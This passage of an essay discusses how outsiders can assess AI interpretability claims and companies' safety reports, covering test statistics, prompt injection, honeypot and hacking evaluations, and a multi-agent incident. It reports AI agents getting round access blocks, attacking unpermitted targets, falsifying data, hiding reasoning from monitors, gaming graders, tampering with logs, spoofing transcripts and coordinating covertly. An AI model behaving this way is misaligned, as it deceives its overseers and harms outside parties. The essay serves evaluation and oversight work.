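| Does it predict new cases? | Laypeople, if they get clear examples | Similar scores in two studies of images; untested for language models |
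| Does it beat a suitable control? | Scientists with task expertise, if someone has specified the control | Untested |
| Does it identify a cause? | Specialists with access to the model, though they may disagree | Untested |

A written list might let a scientist from another field judge the controls. It would have to match controls to claims, since a general instruction to "include a control" would leave out the part that takes subject expertise. Specialists could write entries like these:

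| If the paper claims that | It should repeat the analysis with |
|---|---|
| the model learned the concept in training | random weights throughout the model |
| the concept isn't already present in the numbers that represent each word | those numbers unchanged and random weights elsewhere |
| the autoencoder's training found the features | an autoencoder with random parts |
| activity distinguishes true sentences from false ones | the "true" and "false" labels shuffled |

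A statistician or neuroscientist could then check whether the paper includes the right comparison, uses enough random versions and reports the difference with its uncertainty. These conditions are specific, like those that worked best in rubrics, and the paper should contain the information needed to check them. Many of the controls also take little computing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several need no retraining and no more computing than running the model once.

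*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses a written procedure of this kind, with fixed rules for classifying features in a model of particle-physics data. A feature that correlates with a physical property is only a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" if it also passes intervention tests. These labels show readers how thoroughly each claim has been tested, but the researchers didn't test whether outsiders could apply the rules.

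This list, like any list of past failures, would help least with new kinds of error. Authors could also learn to include every listed control and still make a mistake that the list doesn't cover. To measure how much the list helps, an organiser could remove the controls from some interpretability papers and replace them with unsuitable ones in others. Scientists from other fields would review the papers, some with the list and some without it, and interpretability researchers would review the same papers. The unsuitable controls would be the more important test, because a reader can notice that a control is missing without knowing which one the claim requires.

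## Judging the safety results that AI companies report

Most results in a company's system card are counts of how often a model did something wrong, which makes them look simpler than interpretability claims. But a reader has to work out what each count covers, because the company usually chooses the test, runs it and decides what to publish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical test, of whether OpenAI's models would cheat when a task was too hard. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It also planted a flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on this "honeypot" in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

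### What zero failures can rule out

The number of runs matters a lot here. The card's description of the test gives percentages instead of counts, but it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. That implies at least 400 runs, because one case in fewer runs would round to 0.3% or more.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

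p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in 300 runs, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Independent runs, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million similar uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
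| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

For 400 runs, the limit is about 0.75%, but only if the runs were independent. Suppose they were 20 attempts at each of 20 problems, and the model always behaves the same way on a given problem. There would be only 20 independent observations, and the limit would be about 14%. The grader must also detect every failure for the formula to hold. If it detects only half of them, the limit for 300 runs doubles to 2%.

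Small tests can easily miss rare failures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Attempts and thresholds

A failure rate also depends on how hard the testers tried to cause a failure. In prompt injection, a common attack on AI agents, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, an outside company, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time.

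Repeated attempts explain some of the difference. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is

1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

Gray Swan's attacks were probably also more effective in general, or better suited to Astra. A reader can do the calculation without knowing how prompt injection works, but would need a specialist to judge which set of attacks is closer to what criminals will try.

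Summaries can also hide differences between tests. The card's overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting safety and security boundaries, and the detailed results support this. When a second AI model blocked one of its actions, Astra never tried to get round the block, while Sol did in 5% of runs. But when the obstacle was a warning from the computer system, such as "access denied", Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but someone who read only about the first test would think much too well of Astra.

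OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra. This makes the results more informative, because training against a test can remove the failures it detects and leave others in place.

Companies also compare results with thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores on the test were already near the top of the scale and the model had tried to influence only simulated people.

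Both reasons are sensible, but the use of simulated people would have been just as good a reason to discount a low score. A non-specialist can ask whether the company would have discounted a reassuring result in the same way. Companies sometimes report unwelcome results without discounting them, as OpenAI did when it said that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

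### Whether the test resembles real use

The UK's AI Security Institute also gave Astra difficult hacking problems, but here the temptation was to attack outside software projects whose code might help the model reach its target. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, which made such attacks possible. Other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, so no real project was at risk.

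When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code, for example, and invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

The honeypot test and the institute's test both measure whether a model stays within its permitted targets when it can't solve a hard hacking problem. The honeypot test found no violations, while the institute's test found them in about one run in eight. OpenAI warns that the honeypot result is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test involved only two planted services.

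In psychology, two tests of the same trait should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. Someone trained in psychological testing would probably notice that the two hacking tests disagree, even without understanding either attack, but would need to know more about the model and the tests to explain why.

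OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. An AI monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

That is a fall of 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, against the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, whose requests may differ from the public's, so OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

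### Models that recognise a test

In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at its second-highest reported effort setting and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo had three days to test the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

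This awareness could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute does not yet know how much this affected the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 12% is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted scope.

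In the coding simulation, OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because misbehaviour is harder to see. OpenAI expects highly destructive behaviour to be visible from the model's actions alone, but says subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, would be hard to distinguish from honest mistakes.

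Readers will notice this only if they combine two parts of the card that are far apart. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside commentary, combines them and calls fewer attempts at misbehaviour together with better hiding "exactly the scary combination". OpenAI's evidence of hiding comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so the evidence shows more about whether Astra can hide misbehaviour than about whether it tends to.

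### Criticism from other sciences

Several of these checks require general training in research methods. Bean and colleagues surveyed AI benchmarks and found few statistical tests and many contested definitions. They also published a checklist for benchmark designers, which reviewers could use too. Reviewers should be able to tell from a card's text whether it reports uncertainty or defines what a test measures. But the survey used experts to review benchmarks in their own areas, so it doesn't show how many of the same faults a statistician or psychologist would find.

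People who know another science can also spot faults that aren't on a checklist. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They recommended that research on scheming avoid the same mistakes.

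A single transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developers isn't enough to establish why the model behaved that way. Similarly, a chimpanzee that signs "water" and then "bird" when it sees a swan may have invented a phrase, or may have named two things it saw. To decide between such explanations, a researcher needs to know how often the behaviour happens, what happens under other conditions, and what each explanation predicts.

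Newer tests partly address the complaint about anecdotes. Apollo measured a rate, 17 cases in 10,000 runs, and also ran a comparison in which the prompt explained why false data would cause harm. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 of those runs. The comparison helps show when the behaviour occurs but doesn't settle why. The model might have weighed the harm, or the extra text might have made accuracy seem more important.

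Defenders of scheming research can also argue that one well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, which may be all a safety team needs to know before looking for it.

Summerfield and his co-authors all worked at the AI Security Institute, so they already knew about AI safety. Their paper is a good example of what a second field can contribute, but someone who knew only about ape research might not have known which AI experiments had the same problem.

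### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Some safety results depend on judging whether each of a model's answers was safe. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four AI models. The models were answering invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After practising together for 90 minutes with a detailed rubric, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

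The psychiatrists agreed poorly when scoring the answers. Real differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from the raters and from error. Psychiatrist A, the most generous, gave an average score of 4.19 across all factors, and psychiatrist C, the strictest, gave 3.64. The largest gap was 1.69 points, on whether an answer was clear about the AI's limits.

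C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on that factor, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained in an interview that they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A gave high scores to answers that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

This was more than a personal offset like those of DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters, because C gave nearly every answer the same score on this factor and so hardly ranked them. Averaging the scores wouldn't help much either, because the average would match neither psychiatrist's rule.

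The paper's harm scores are also hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues say that 5 was the best score on every factor, but later say that higher scores on the two harm factors meant more potential harm. C gave the highest scores on both, so C was either the most or the least worried about harm, depending on which description is right. A careful reader can notice this contradiction without training in psychiatry.

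The study had only three raters and no non-specialists rated the same answers, so it can't show whether laypeople would have agreed with one another more or less than the psychiatrists did. It does show that "a psychiatrist checked it" is incomplete information. When OpenAI reports that Astra improved in simulated conversations about mental health, the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and psychiatrist C might object to a policy that psychiatrist A would accept.

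Some of the disagreement would disappear if a company published its rule and asked raters only whether each answer followed it. Almost anyone could check whether an answer says it comes from an AI. Whether every answer *should* say so is a question about values as well as medicine, and patients might reasonably want to help decide it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

For many safety results, an outsider's access to the evidence matters as much as expertise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report on the incident.

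The investigators reconstructed what the agents had been trying to do. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board.

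noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An outsider who received a set of transcripts and took them at face value could have been badly misled, however much they knew about AI.

The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages, according to noze. To read them all in six days, three people reading eight hours a day would each have had to read about eight messages a minute. They must have relied heavily on samples, searches or AI help.

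METR did the work without payment, but OpenAI controlled some of the conditions. The investigation focused mostly on 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as part of the incident. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

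All three investigators were specialists, so the case doesn't show what non-specialists would have learned with the same access. A detective or forensic accountant might be good at reconstructing events from thousands of messages, but might not know how an agent could fake a transcript.

Outsiders can sometimes judge a company's safety results with less access if the company answers the right questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent the company an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. A specialist has to write such a checklist, because the questions must cover the ways a company's testing could go wrong. The method also depends on the company answering truthfully.

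### Who has to check, and what they must know

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, agreeing to let outsiders check their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members.

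In December the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditor must be independent, but Mascellino's account of the two-page text mentions no required training or experience. A company could apparently choose an accounting firm, a security company or a group of alignment researchers, which would be good at finding quite different problems.

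Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. California and New York only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

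The Illinois law deals with expertise, independence and access separately:

| Requirement | What the Illinois law says |
|---|---|
| Expertise | The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
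| Access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking |

An audit firm needs experience of hiring specialists, but it doesn't have to consist of them, and the law doesn't explicitly require them to work on every audit. Non-specialists could be suited to much of the work, because checking whether a company published its safety framework, followed its own procedures and made someone responsible for them is close to what ordinary auditors do.

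Other parts of the audit look harder. It covers a section of the law that also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To decide whether "no attacks in our test" is misleading, an auditor would need to know how the test worked, whether the model recognised it as a test, and what other tests had found. An accountant could calculate the upper limit on the failure rate but would probably need a specialist for the rest.

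A company could also pass the audit with a weak safety framework. The law lets developers define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Industry opponents of the bill objected that AI auditing had no nationally recognised standards, so auditors might have to make subjective judgements.

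The auditor's report must list the people who did the work and describe their methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the redacted copy still includes the names and methods, an outsider can at least find out whether anyone on the team had worked on the risks in question.
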